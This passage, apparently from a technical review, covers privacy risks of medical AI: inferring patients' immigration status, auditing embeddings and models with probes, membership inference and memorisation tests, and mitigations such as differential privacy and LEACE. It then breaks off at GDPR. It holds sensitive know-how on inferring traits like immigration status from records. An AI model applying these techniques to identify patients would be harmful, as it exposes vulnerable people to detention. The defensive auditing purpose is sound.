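There are good medical reasons to record a patient's immigration status. A note spares the patient from explaining her situation to every new doctor. It can help a psychiatrist understand that she sleeps badly because she fears deportation, and a social worker can use it to identify insurance and charity schemes that might accept her. Without the note, a colleague may prescribe a treatment she cannot afford or refer her to a service that will turn her away.

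The main argument against recording immigration status is that the note reaches people the patient never chose to tell. Hospitals exchange records, and staff copy old notes into new ones, so the word "undocumented" can remain in a file for years after the patient has gained legal status. The word may also change how staff treat the patient. Nurses already use words such as "demanding" more often about Black patients, and a colleague who resents undocumented immigrants could be less patient with this one. The label might also change a language model's output, as happened with some models when researchers added one line saying that a patient had no insurance or needed an interpreter.

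Most of the benefits of recording immigration status don't require naming it. A doctor can write that a patient grew up where tuberculosis is common, that she is very anxious about being separated from her children, or that a social worker has found a way to pay for her dialysis. The next clinician can act on these details, but not on the word "undocumented." Physicians for Human Rights advises keeping status out of the medical record, and for routine notes that seems right. An exception is a patient who wants a doctor to document her history as evidence for an asylum claim, and she should decide whether the record includes her status.

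However, leaving every mention of immigration out of the chart would not have protected anyone in the Medicaid case, because ICE obtained patients' status and addresses from insurance data. For an undocumented patient in hospital, enrolling in Emergency Medicaid may carry more risk than anything the doctor writes.

The substitutes can also be revealing. A childhood abroad, an interpreter and an unusual source of payment are each harmless in a note, but a reader or a model can infer a good deal about the patient from the combination.

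### What inference would add

Inferring immigration status from medical records would add almost nothing for someone already on ICE's list of removal cases. ICE knows that person's status and needs an address, which Medicaid can supply. Inference would matter more for people the government has never identified, such as a man who crossed the border unnoticed, pays cash at a clinic and has never told his doctor how he came to the country. At present, his best protection is that nobody has recorded his status. That would protect him less if a model could infer his status from the rest of his record.

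Crudely inferring immigration status from health records does not require machine learning. For example, anyone with the right file could apply the Texas hepatitis study's rule about missing Social Security numbers.

At current accuracy, using a model to identify undocumented patients would be bad for nearly everyone. Suppose an agency obtained the records of 100,000 patients, 3,000 of them undocumented, and used a model with the same error rates as the Toronto birthplace classifier.

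| | Correct flags | Missed | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto error rates | about 1,600 | about 1,400 | about 16,300 | 9% |
| Imagined better model (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 2,700 | 300 | 970 | 74% |

In the first row, the agency would wrongly suspect ten people for every undocumented patient it found, and would still miss nearly half of the undocumented patients. Even this is probably optimistic, because the Toronto model predicted only whether patients were born abroad, and legal status is harder to infer. No published model of legal status comes close to the accuracy in the second row, but even a system that accurate would cause harm. The agency would identify nine in ten of the patients who had tried to keep their status private, and would still wrongly suspect almost a thousand other people.

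An agency could check the flags against its own files before sending officers out. It could quickly clear people with a visa or green card. Citizens born in the United States might be harder to clear because, like people who entered the country unnoticed, they have no immigration file. The agency might not be able to tell the two groups apart unless it also checked birth, passport or Social Security records.

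Lists based on official data can also be wrong. NPR reports that after CMS began checking enrollees' immigration status, one state reviewed everyone CMS had flagged and found that they all remained eligible for Medicaid. This is one state's experience, and CMS was asking for verification rather than accusing anyone of being in the country illegally. Still, a model that guesses immigration status from diagnoses and word counts would have much weaker evidence than CMS did.

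A low success rate may not deter an agency if its mistakes mostly harm other people. A wrong flag might take up an hour of an officer's time, while the person flagged could face questioning or detention. Patients who heard about such a system might also stop going to the doctor, however often it was wrong, because they could not know in advance how it would classify them.

Training a model to infer immigration status from medical records requires many records labelled with that status, and hospitals rarely have the labels. The access that CMS appears to have given ICE in 2025 could have supplied both, because it covered patients' medical information and their recorded status. Nothing suggests that ICE trained a model on this data. But the December ruling's ban on sharing health records in the 22 states may matter beyond keeping diagnoses private, because it also withholds data that could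 be used to train a model to guess the status of patients who never disclosed it.

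## Testing what a model or embedding reveals about a patient

Hospitals often share medical data in a reduced form, such as by sending a research partner embeddings instead of X-rays or letting outsiders query a model trained on patients' notes. Before a release, a hospital can run an audit in which its own staff act as attackers and try to recover sensitive attributes. The result depends on what the staff have to work with and on what score the hospital compares theirs to.

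### The attacker and the output

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic attacker. A hospital releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that its partners can train models to detect a collapsed lung. One partner wants to know which patients have a chest tube, which would reveal their past treatment. It has everyone's embeddings and the clinical records of its own patients, so it can train a classifier on its own patients and apply it to the other patients' embeddings. The equivalent for immigration status would be an agency that already knows the status of some patients, perhaps from insurance files.

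An attacker may instead have other brain scans of the same people, for example from a second clinic. Bajar and colleagues tested an attack that turns these scans into embeddings with the same public model and looks for the closest match in the release. With the most revealing model, the closest match came from the same person for more than 90% of scans in one dataset, and the best result in the other dataset was 99%. If the attacker's scans carry names, a match identifies the patient. However, these datasets were small, and some people in the smaller one had more than one scan from the same visit. Finding a match among thousands of patients would be harder.

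The auditor also has to test exactly what the recipient will get. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have diabetes, half are migrants, and the two are unrelated. One number in the embedding is 1 for patients who are either diabetic or migrants but not both, and 0 for everyone else. This number alone doesn't help anyone guess who is a migrant, but someone who also has the diagnoses can work out every patient's migrant status. If the hospital planned to release the diagnoses too, an audit of the embeddings alone would miss this.

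### Probes of different strength

The next step is to train probes on the output and test them on new patients. A linear probe is a sensible start because it is quick and needs little data, but it can miss patterns that a small neural network could easily learn. For example, migrants might have either very high or very low values of some number in the embedding, while other patients have values in between. A linear probe would find almost nothing in this case, because it can only learn that higher values make the trait more likely or less likely.

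This matters most when a hospital has tried to remove a trait from its embeddings. Askari and Golnari erased linearly readable information about sex, race and age from X-ray embeddings, then tested what remained. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on radiology images, the erasure lowered a linear probe's AUC for predicting sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. Even 0.683 was higher than the method should allow, possibly because the researchers fitted the erasure to single images but ran the probes on each patient's average embedding.

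Testing a probe on the same patients used to fit the erasure can't show whether the embeddings still reveal the erased attribute. He et al. got an AUC of exactly 0.5 this way, but their method mathematically guarantees that result regardless of what the embeddings contain. On new patients, their best attack reached an AUC of 0.804.

A failed probe shows only that one classifier, trained on a certain number of labelled patients, did not find the trait. In the chest-tube study, the attacker had so few examples of one combination of tube and diagnosis that its automatic procedure sometimes chose the weaker of two classifiers. For two of the three models that produced embeddings, this gave AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648, while the stronger classifier, a neural network, would have reached 0.723 and 0.731. A hospital that knows of 40 refugees among its patients could easily fail to detect refugee status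 where an agency with a list of thousands would succeed.

A few patients can also be easy to identify even when the AUC is near 0.5. The Toronto text rules missed nearly all immigrants, for an AUC of about 0.53, but almost everyone they flagged was an immigrant. An auditor should therefore report both the AUC and how often the most confident guesses are correct.

### Why chance is often the wrong baseline

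A probe that beats chance doesn't necessarily show that releasing a model or embedding does harm, because an attacker may be able to guess the trait just as well without it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) studies attribute inference, in which an attacker who has most of a patient's record uses a model to work out a missing entry. The paper compares this with imputation by an attacker who has no access to the model.

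Researchers trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attackers had to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 whose records were in the training data. About 28% of patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28 times out of 100. The table shows the average number of correct picks out of 100.

| Labelled records the attacker has | No access to the model | Can see its predictions | Can see its internal workings |
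|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model's predictions revealed almost nothing extra about patients in the top row's test. The 60% there is well above chance, but an attacker with the same 5,000 records and no model did about as well. Two earlier published attacks were right for only about 60% of patients, when always answering "not Hispanic" would have been right for 72%.

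The exception was an attacker with few records and a copy of the model. This attacker found the ten units in the network whose activity was most closely related to Hispanic ethnicity and used them to make its choices. The network had learned patterns from 50,000 patients that the attacker could not have learned from 50. This case is more worrying for immigration status because labelled records are scarce, so most attackers would have only a few, like those nearer the bottom of the table.

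Patients can't protect themselves from this attack by keeping their records out of the training data. Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 Hispanic patients whom the network exposed most clearly and retrained it. About 23 of them were still exposed, because the network had learned the same patterns from other people. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, made no clear difference either.

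### What a permitted label already reveals

Embeddings pose a similar problem. A hospital releases them for a purpose, such as predicting a diagnosis, and the diagnosis may itself be a clue to the trait. Inferring the trait from this permitted label is imputation. Conditional leakage, which He and colleagues separate from imputation, is whatever the embedding reveals about the trait beyond what the label reveals.

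Let *W* be the permitted label and *Z* the sensitive trait, each either yes or no. Let β be the share of people with the trait who have the label, minus the share of people without the trait who have it. Someone who has only the label can infer the trait with an AUC of up to

ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2.

If a clinic's records show a tuberculosis test for 60% of migrants and 20% of other patients, then β is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.70. To see why, suppose we pick one migrant and one non-migrant at random and guess that the one with the test is the migrant. In 48% of pairs (0.6 × 0.8), only the migrant has had the test, so the guess is right. In 8% (0.4 × 0.2), only the other patient has had it, so the guess is wrong. In the remaining 44%, both or neither have had it, so we guess at random and are right half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

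In this invented example, if an attack on the embeddings scores clearly above 0.70, the embeddings must reveal more than who was tested. But a score of 0.68 does not show that they are safe.

| Pairs of one migrant and one non-migrant | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly using the label alone | Ranked correctly by an attack on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tested or neither tested | 44% | 50% | 90% |
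| Only one of them tested | 56% | 86% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The attack scores below the ceiling overall, but it distinguishes migrants from non-migrants very well among patients with the same test status. An attacker who also knew who had been tested could combine that knowledge with the attack and score much higher than 0.70. The auditor should therefore calculate the AUC separately for patients with and without the label, because an average could hide a leak that affects only one group.

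The chest-tube study found a real case of this. Among 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of those with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the ceiling was 0.886. The original embeddings gave an AUC of 0.934, which is above the ceiling. After the researchers tried to erase the information about tubes, the AUC fell to 0.804, so a hospital that checked only the ceiling would have passed the embeddings. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still had an AUC of 0.771, above the limit of about 0.58 that the researchers had set for noise.

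The within-group test needs enough patients in every combination of label and trait. Each round of testing in this study had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. The shortage would usually be worse for refugees, and a permitted task with several labels would divide the patients into smaller groups.

The ceiling also does not show whether the permitted label is safe to share. Enrolment in Emergency Medicaid, for example, could be a strong clue that a patient is undocumented, and embeddings that added nothing to that label would pass the test. As Jayaraman and Evans point out, the source of a correct inference makes no difference to the person it harms. The hospital still needs to know the source, because it can fix a leak in the embeddings by changing them but can prevent imputation only by withholding the label.

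### Whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular patient. Knowing this may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population. But a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work is trained on people with cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. Similarly, membership in the training data of a model built at a refugee clinic would suggest that the patient is a refugee, even if the model doesn't encode refugee status.

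The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about records they were trained on. An auditor can measure how exposed a record is by training many models, half of them with the record and half without it, and comparing their confidence. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the confidence scores in each half, and the scores follow bell curves, the AUC for that record is

membership AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

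where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

An attacker needs at least part of a patient's record to query the model. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting whether a record was in the training data is therefore not enough to show a privacy risk, and that auditors should check how little information the attack requires. Someone who already has a patient's complete record may learn nothing important from confirming that a hospital used it to train the model.

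Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, ran these attacks on models that read electrocardiograms and concluded that they might not pose a severe risk when attackers have realistic knowledge. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk for each patient in seven datasets, including electrocardiograms and emergency department records. Average success was close to guessing, but every dataset had a few highly exposed patients. The two results can both be true because a few exposed patients barely change the average. If the attack worked perfectly on 1% of patients and no better than guessing on the rest, the average AUC would be 0.505.

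Among the most exposed 1% of emergency records, Medicaid patients appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset, and Black patients 31% more often. Small groups tended to be at greater risk, probably because a model has fewer similar patients to learn from and fits each one more closely. Larger models were also riskier. On skin images, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to about one in ten with the largest. Some emergency patients remained exposed to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

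Knolle and colleagues used 200 models per dataset for these measurements, which few attackers would do. They also tried a less demanding attack on two public X-ray models, using a single existing model for comparison, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected differences between the hospitals' X-rays.

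### What a language model repeats from its training notes

A language model trained on clinical notes can also write out what it has memorised. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes from American family practices, with patients' names left in. They gave it some facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV and depression.

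The model might guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having memorised anything. To measure this, the researchers repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. Any extra success with the patients in the training data must come from training on their notes.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for patients in the training data | Advantage over similar patients outside it |
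|---|---|---|
| Public facts such as age, sex and occupation | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row is alarming because an appointment reminder contains much of this information. The AUC in that row was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. However, Ronaghi and colleagues calculated these figures only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of the notes in each case. The model had also had no further training to refuse such requests, and removing names from the notes first would probably make the attack harder.

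Counting copied text alone would have exaggerated the problem because, with the appointment details, 36% of the memorised text was standard wording such as "negative for chest pain". An audit for immigration status would also need to check for standard wording, since a clinic's template might include "interpreter offered" in every note.

### Whether encoding a trait exposes patients

If models that encode less about patients' race, sex and age also exposed fewer patients to membership inference, one remedy could address both problems. Askari and Golnari tested for this link on their Stanford X-rays, from the CheXpert collection, and on X-rays of 15,000 patients from the NIH collection. They used only two of their three foundation models on the NIH X-rays. They kept the models frozen so that the embeddings never changed.

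For each configuration, the researchers trained 200 small classifiers to detect disease from the embeddings. Each classifier learned from a random half of 10,500 patients, and every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. This let them calculate a membership AUC for each patient. They also used linear probes to measure how clearly each patient's embeddings revealed sex, age group and, at Stanford, race.

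The type of classifier made a large difference to exposure. These are the results for RAD-DINO embeddings of the Stanford X-rays.

| | Linear classifier | Larger classifier (small neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for detecting disease | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| Membership AUC | 0.694 | 0.907 |
| Patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 | 1.4% | 59.6% |

The larger classifier exposed far more patients and was no better at finding disease. The exposure came partly from its size and partly from how long it was trained. When the researchers trained it for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, its membership AUC fell to 0.694, the same as the linear classifier's, and it detected disease just as well.

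How clearly a patient's embeddings showed their demographics was almost uncorrelated with how exposed that patient was. Across 72 comparisons on the Stanford data, covering different traits, classifiers, foundation models and random splits, the strongest correlation was 0.035. To conclude that there was no meaningful link, the researchers required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, rather than relying on the lack of a significant result. All 72 comparisons met that standard.

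In the NIH data, 22 of 28 comparisons met the criterion. The six exceptions all concerned age in fully trained larger classifiers, with negative correlations between −0.09 and −0.15. In these cases, patients whose age was easier to infer were slightly less exposed, whereas the theory predicts that they would be more exposed. The most exposed patients tended to be medically unusual, with many findings, rare findings or embeddings unlike those of other patients. These features left most of the variation in exposure between patients unexplained.

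Erasing demographic information from the embeddings gave the same result. In the Stanford data, the membership AUC stayed at about 0.69 for the linear classifier and 0.91 for the larger one. The same erasure had narrowed the underdiagnosis gaps for younger patients, but it did not help every age group. With one foundation model, BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over were wrongly labelled healthy 2.7 percentage points less often than the largest age group before the erasure and 3.5 points more often after it.

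This is good evidence that a hospital has to audit fairness and membership separately, but weaker evidence that demographic information plays no part in exposure. The erasure left much of that information behind, and a neural network could still use it to predict sex. The three foundation models also ranked in the same order for encoding and exposure, with RAD-DINO highest on both, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

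The study measured exposure only for patients whose X-rays trained the small classifiers, not those whose X-rays trained the foundation models. RAD-DINO's original training data included the Stanford collection, so the Stanford patients may be exposed in ways this audit could not detect. A hospital that retrains a whole foundation model on its own patients' data would need a new audit.

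## Technical ways to limit what can be inferred

A hospital that finds a leak of sensitive attributes can edit the text before a model processes it, change how the model is trained, alter the embeddings, or restrict what it shares. These methods protect against different attackers, and only some come with a mathematical guarantee.

### Editing the text

Redaction means deleting the words that state or strongly suggest a trait. It works against a person who searches the notes for "undocumented", but much less well against a classifier. When Adam and colleagues deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC for predicting race was still 0.73. Deleting more would start to remove words that doctors need, such as "sickle".

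A trait can be inferred from text that rarely mentions it. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.1 summarise hospital stays from the Boston records. Their test used 2,500 stays, 500 from each of five recorded racial groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a racial group, yet a classifier trained on such summaries chose the right group about 30% of the time. Accuracy was also 30% for summaries written by hospital staff, and 33% with a simpler classifier that counted words and word pairs. The clues are probably illnesses, medications and social history, and a summary without those would be of little use to the next doctor.

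Telling the model to ignore race is easier than redaction, but it achieves even less and guarantees no protection against any attacker. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to stay neutral about race, the classifier inferred race from the summaries equally well. The instruction also increased the share of summaries containing words such as "race" or "racial identity" from less than 0.1% to 46%. In the triage experiment by Aljohani and colleagues, models likewise changed their ratings in response to details they had been told to ignore.

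### Training against an adversary

As a language model reads a note, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, or vector. A hospital's software may store one vector per note for searching or monitoring, with looser access rules than for the note itself. Liu and colleagues tested two vectors that a system might store. One is the vector for the last token before the model starts writing its summary, and the other is the average of the vectors for all the tokens the model has read.

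They tried to remove race from the final-token vector with a method called gradient reversal. During training, a small classifier, the adversary, tries to predict race from the vector. Its own settings change in the direction that improves its predictions. When the same correction reaches the language model, the software flips its sign, so the language model changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse. The language model therefore learns to minimise

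summary error − λ × adversary's error,

where λ sets how much hiding race matters compared with writing good summaries. The researchers then discarded the adversary and trained new probes on the finished vectors, because a model can learn to fool one particular adversary without removing the information.

| Training of the language model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,000 steps | 0.230 | 0.219 |
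| Gradient reversal, 1,200 steps | 0.203 | 0.206 |
| Gradient reversal, 2,000 steps | 0.227 | 0.228 |
| Guessing | 0.200 | 0.200 |

There was very little information about race to remove. An accuracy of 0.230 means about 575 correct answers out of 2,500, when guessing would give 500. The 95% intervals for 0.230 and 0.203 overlap, and the two models had trained for different lengths of time. When both had trained for 2,000 steps, the linear probe's accuracy was almost the same on each, and the neural network was slightly more accurate on the model meant to hide race.

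Liu and colleagues chose the 1,200-step version using separate patients, rather than picking the one with the best test result. They saw a similar pattern in another language model, Qwen 2.5, where accuracy was 0.231 after ordinary training, 0.200 when gradient reversal stopped at 1,000 steps, and 0.222 when it continued to 2,000. This makes a temporary effect more believable, but a hospital would have to check every saved version of its model to find it.

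The averaged vector is a bigger problem. A linear probe predicted race from it with an accuracy of about 0.32, with or without gradient reversal on the final token. Applying gradient reversal to the average itself lowered accuracy to 0.308 at best. The researchers suggest that many tokens each carry faint clues to race, which averaging combines. For recorded gender, where guessing gives 0.50, training reduced accuracy on the final token from 0.77 to 0.70 but left it above 0.99 on the average.

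Strengthening the gradient reversal further didn't help. The strongest setting roughly halved the overlap between the model's summaries and the staff's, and the linear probe still reached 0.228. At the chosen setting the loss of quality was small, so gradient reversal is practical. However, it offers no guarantee, and a good result applies only to the vector and the probes that the hospital tested.

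### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. It limits how much any one patient's record can change the resulting model. Let *S* and *S*′ be two sets of records that differ by one patient, and let *M* be the training procedure. For every set of possible results *E*,

P[*M*(*S*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a patient can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 8, a common choice in research, the limit is about 3,000 times. This formal guarantee is weak, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case.

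To train a model this way, the software computes how each record would change the model, shrinks any change larger than a fixed cap (called clipping), sums the changes and adds random noise. The guarantee holds even if an attacker can see the whole model and already has every other patient's record, but it covers only what the model learns from an individual's record. If migrants at a clinic tend to have a certain combination of tests, a model trained this way can still learn that pattern and help someone recognise a migrant whose record was not in the training data.

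Early results for differential privacy in medicine were discouraging. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), the AUC of a logistic regression model predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at an ε of about 3.5. Strong privacy reduced the average AUC for detecting disease in chest X-rays from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Private training now reduces performance less when a model has already learned something useful. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained from different starting points on five collections of chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUC for five findings.

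| What the network had learned from beforehand | Without privacy | With ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Other chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The first row looks best, but its guarantee does not cover the patients whose X-rays the network was first trained on. Protecting those patients too lowers performance by about another five points. Small hospitals have the most to gain from starting with a network already trained on X-rays. In the smallest collection, with 12,000 training X-rays, strict privacy reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.59 for a network first trained on photographs, but only from 0.94 to 0.91 for one first trained on X-rays.

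*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of 74 studies, found that models often remain clinically useful with a privacy budget (ε) of about 10. Models lost little performance on chest X-rays and CT scans but more on skin images, where accuracy in one study fell from 69% to 61% at that budget and to 43% with an ε of 3.

### Why small groups can lose more

Clipping caps every record's influence on the model at the same level, but it can affect groups unequally. Suppose 90 majority patients' records would each raise one of the model's settings by 1, while 10 minority patients' records, which the model currently predicts badly, would each lower it by 5. The minority records account for 50 of the 140 units of total influence, or 36%. With a cap of 1, each minority record's influence falls to 1, and the group's share falls to 10%. The added noise makes a pattern that appears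 in only ten records even harder to learn.

Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replaced the hard cap with a smooth curve and let the cap adjust during training. They report that this reduced differences between groups by up to 87% compared with standard private training, on data that included clinical notes and intensive-care records. The reduction was up to 48% compared with an existing method that adjusts the cap, so the curve does not account for all of the benefit.

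The curve multiplies a pull of size *g* by tanh(*C*/*g*), where *C* is the cap. In the example above, with *C* = 1, each majority patient's pull would shrink from 1 to 0.76 and each minority patient's from 5 to 0.99. The minority's share would be about 13%, slightly better than the 10% under the hard cap. The method reduces the problem mainly by shrinking the majority's pull, and it can't restore the pull of patients far above the cap.

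Evidence is mixed on whether private training harms minorities in clinical models. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no clear increase in the usual measures of unfairness, probably because the private models performed badly for everyone. But they found that Black patients' training records contributed less to correct predictions for other Black patients. Only five of the 74 studies in the review looked at fairness, and the results depended on the task. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a study of private models that generate pictures of faces, found that image quality sometimes falls more for small groups. A hospital therefore has to measure the loss in performance for each group at the privacy budget it intends to use.

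### Erasing a trait from embeddings

A hospital that wants to share embeddings from an existing model can use concept erasure, which alters the embeddings to make a trait such as race harder to infer, without retraining the model. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the best-known method, proves that no linear classifier can predict a trait from embeddings better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. Its method makes these averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

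The formula for an embedding *x* is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average over all patients. *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated. *P* keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the groups' averages, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts what is left from the original embedding. In the simplest case, where the numbers in the embedding are already uncorrelated and migrants differ from other patients only in the average of the first number, LEACE gives everyone the same first number and leaves the rest alone.

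The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only on the data the hospital used to fit the formula and approximate on new patients. A neural network can still use differences between groups in the spread or shape of the data, and Askari and Golnari's networks still recovered patients' sex almost perfectly after a similar erasure.

LEACE also requires labels. To erase refugee status, a hospital must know which patients in its fitting data are refugees and have enough of them to estimate their average embedding.

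### When the task and the trait are associated

He and colleagues proved that erasing a trait conflicts with a permitted task, such as detecting a disease, when the two are associated. Released data that block linear prediction of the trait both among all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis must also lose the linear signal for the disease.

Their chest-tube study shows why. In it, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for other patients, whether or not they have a tube. It then averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the rest. The score contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but LEACE would still remove this difference of 0.77 because it requires the two averages to be equal.

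One way to equalise them is to subtract 0.77 from the score of everyone with a tube.

| Average score | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.77 | 0 |
| All patients | 0.11 | 0.11 |

This adjustment causes two problems. A patient with a tube and a collapsed lung now scores only slightly higher than a patient with neither, so the disease is harder to detect. And among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 0.77 lower than those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to infer whether a patient has a tube. With any other adjustment that keeps the score informative about the disease, the average score must still differ between patients with and without tubes in at least one diagnosis group.

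He and colleagues therefore developed a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis group. It removes up to two directions from the embeddings instead of one, and leaves in place what can be inferred about tubes from the diagnosis alone. The hospital needs labels for both diagnosis and trait to fit the formula, but can then apply it to new embeddings without either label.

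They compared the two methods on RAD-DINO embeddings. The attackers trained on some patients' altered embeddings and guessed about other patients. The figures are AUCs.

| | Original embeddings | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Inferring a tube from embeddings alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
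| Inferring a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The new variant avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in linear classifiers, and it leaked no more than LEACE did about patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the third row would wrongly conclude that it leaked more, because that row includes information that the diagnosis itself reveals. 0.767 is still a serious leak. Neither method stops a neural network from inferring the sensitive attribute, and partners who use neural networks to detect disease gain little from the new variant.

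Another method, which other researchers had proposed for X-rays, predicts each embedding from the protected trait and subtracts the prediction. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUC for inferring tubes by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the untouched embeddings. A hospital that applied it without testing would have unknowingly made the inference more accurate.

The choice between the two versions of LEACE matters only when the task and the trait are closely linked. He et al. repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. The task-conditional version preserved clearly more accuracy in the most strongly associated third of pairs and made almost no difference in the rest. For removing refugee status, this version might help with embeddings used to detect latent tuberculosis, but probably not with those used to detect fractures.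 It would also be hard to fit, because it needs data from refugees both with and without the disease. In the X-ray study, only about 100 patients in each round of fitting had a tube but no collapsed lung, which is few for embeddings of 768 numbers.

### Restricting what leaves the hospital

The most dependable protection is not to release the embeddings, because nobody can run a probe on vectors they don't have, however powerful their classifier. The hospital could train a partner's disease model on its own computers and return only the predictions. The partner would lose the freedom to try new ideas on the data, and the hospital would have to do more of the work. The hospital also has no reason to store a summarising model's averaged vector if the software that monitors the model can work without it.

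An attacker who sees only a model's predictions can still impute sensitive attributes, but predictions tend to reveal less than the model's internal numbers. Jayaraman and Evans found this in their Texas experiment when the attacker had few labelled records.

If the hospital does release a model, choosing a smaller one or stopping its training early may expose fewer of the patients it learned from, as in Askari and Golnari's membership tests. Both measures take little effort, but neither guarantees privacy. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* cites evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, leak more than older image networks, possibly because they can store more. It also cites a study in which shallow networks were more exposed, so a hospital should test its own model rather than rely on size.

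He and colleagues recommend access limits and data use agreements where attackers using neural networks are a concern. These measures work with a partner who intends to follow them, but they are less useful once the data has been passed on, as the states found when ICE gave Medicaid data to Palantir.

### Different remedies for privacy and fairness

Making a trait harder to infer doesn't make a model fairer. In the summarising experiment, the gap in summary quality between the best and worst served racial groups was already small with ordinary training, at 0.42 points against an average score of about 15. Hiding race with gradient reversal left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.40 points.

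Erasure can help one group while harming another. In the simplest case, equalising average scores lowers the scores of the group in which the disease is more common and raises those of the other group. With a single cut-off, the model then misses more disease in the first group and less in the second. This may explain why Askari and Golnari's erasure helped younger patients, who are ill less often, but not patients over 80 in one of the models. The erasure shifted errors between age groups rather than correcting a mistake about age.

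Knolle and colleagues found that patients from small groups tend to be the most exposed to membership inference, so they have the most to gain from differential privacy. But the clipping and noise it uses can also make the model worse for them. Collecting more records from these groups could help with both problems.

A hospital that uses patients' race to compare error rates can still withhold both race and embeddings from its partners. If it has no record of which patients are undocumented, it can still withhold embeddings, but it can't fit an eraser to hide that status, because fitting one requires those records.

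## Laws on inferring, recording and sharing sensitive attributes

No technical method reliably hides a trait from a determined attacker, so patients also depend on rules about what others may do with their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who handles data about identifiable people and gives extra protection to certain kinds of information. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to certain organisations, chiefly health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that process data for them.

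### Inferring a trait

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and medical care. The leading case on whether inferred information counts as special-category data came from Lithuania and did not concern medicine.

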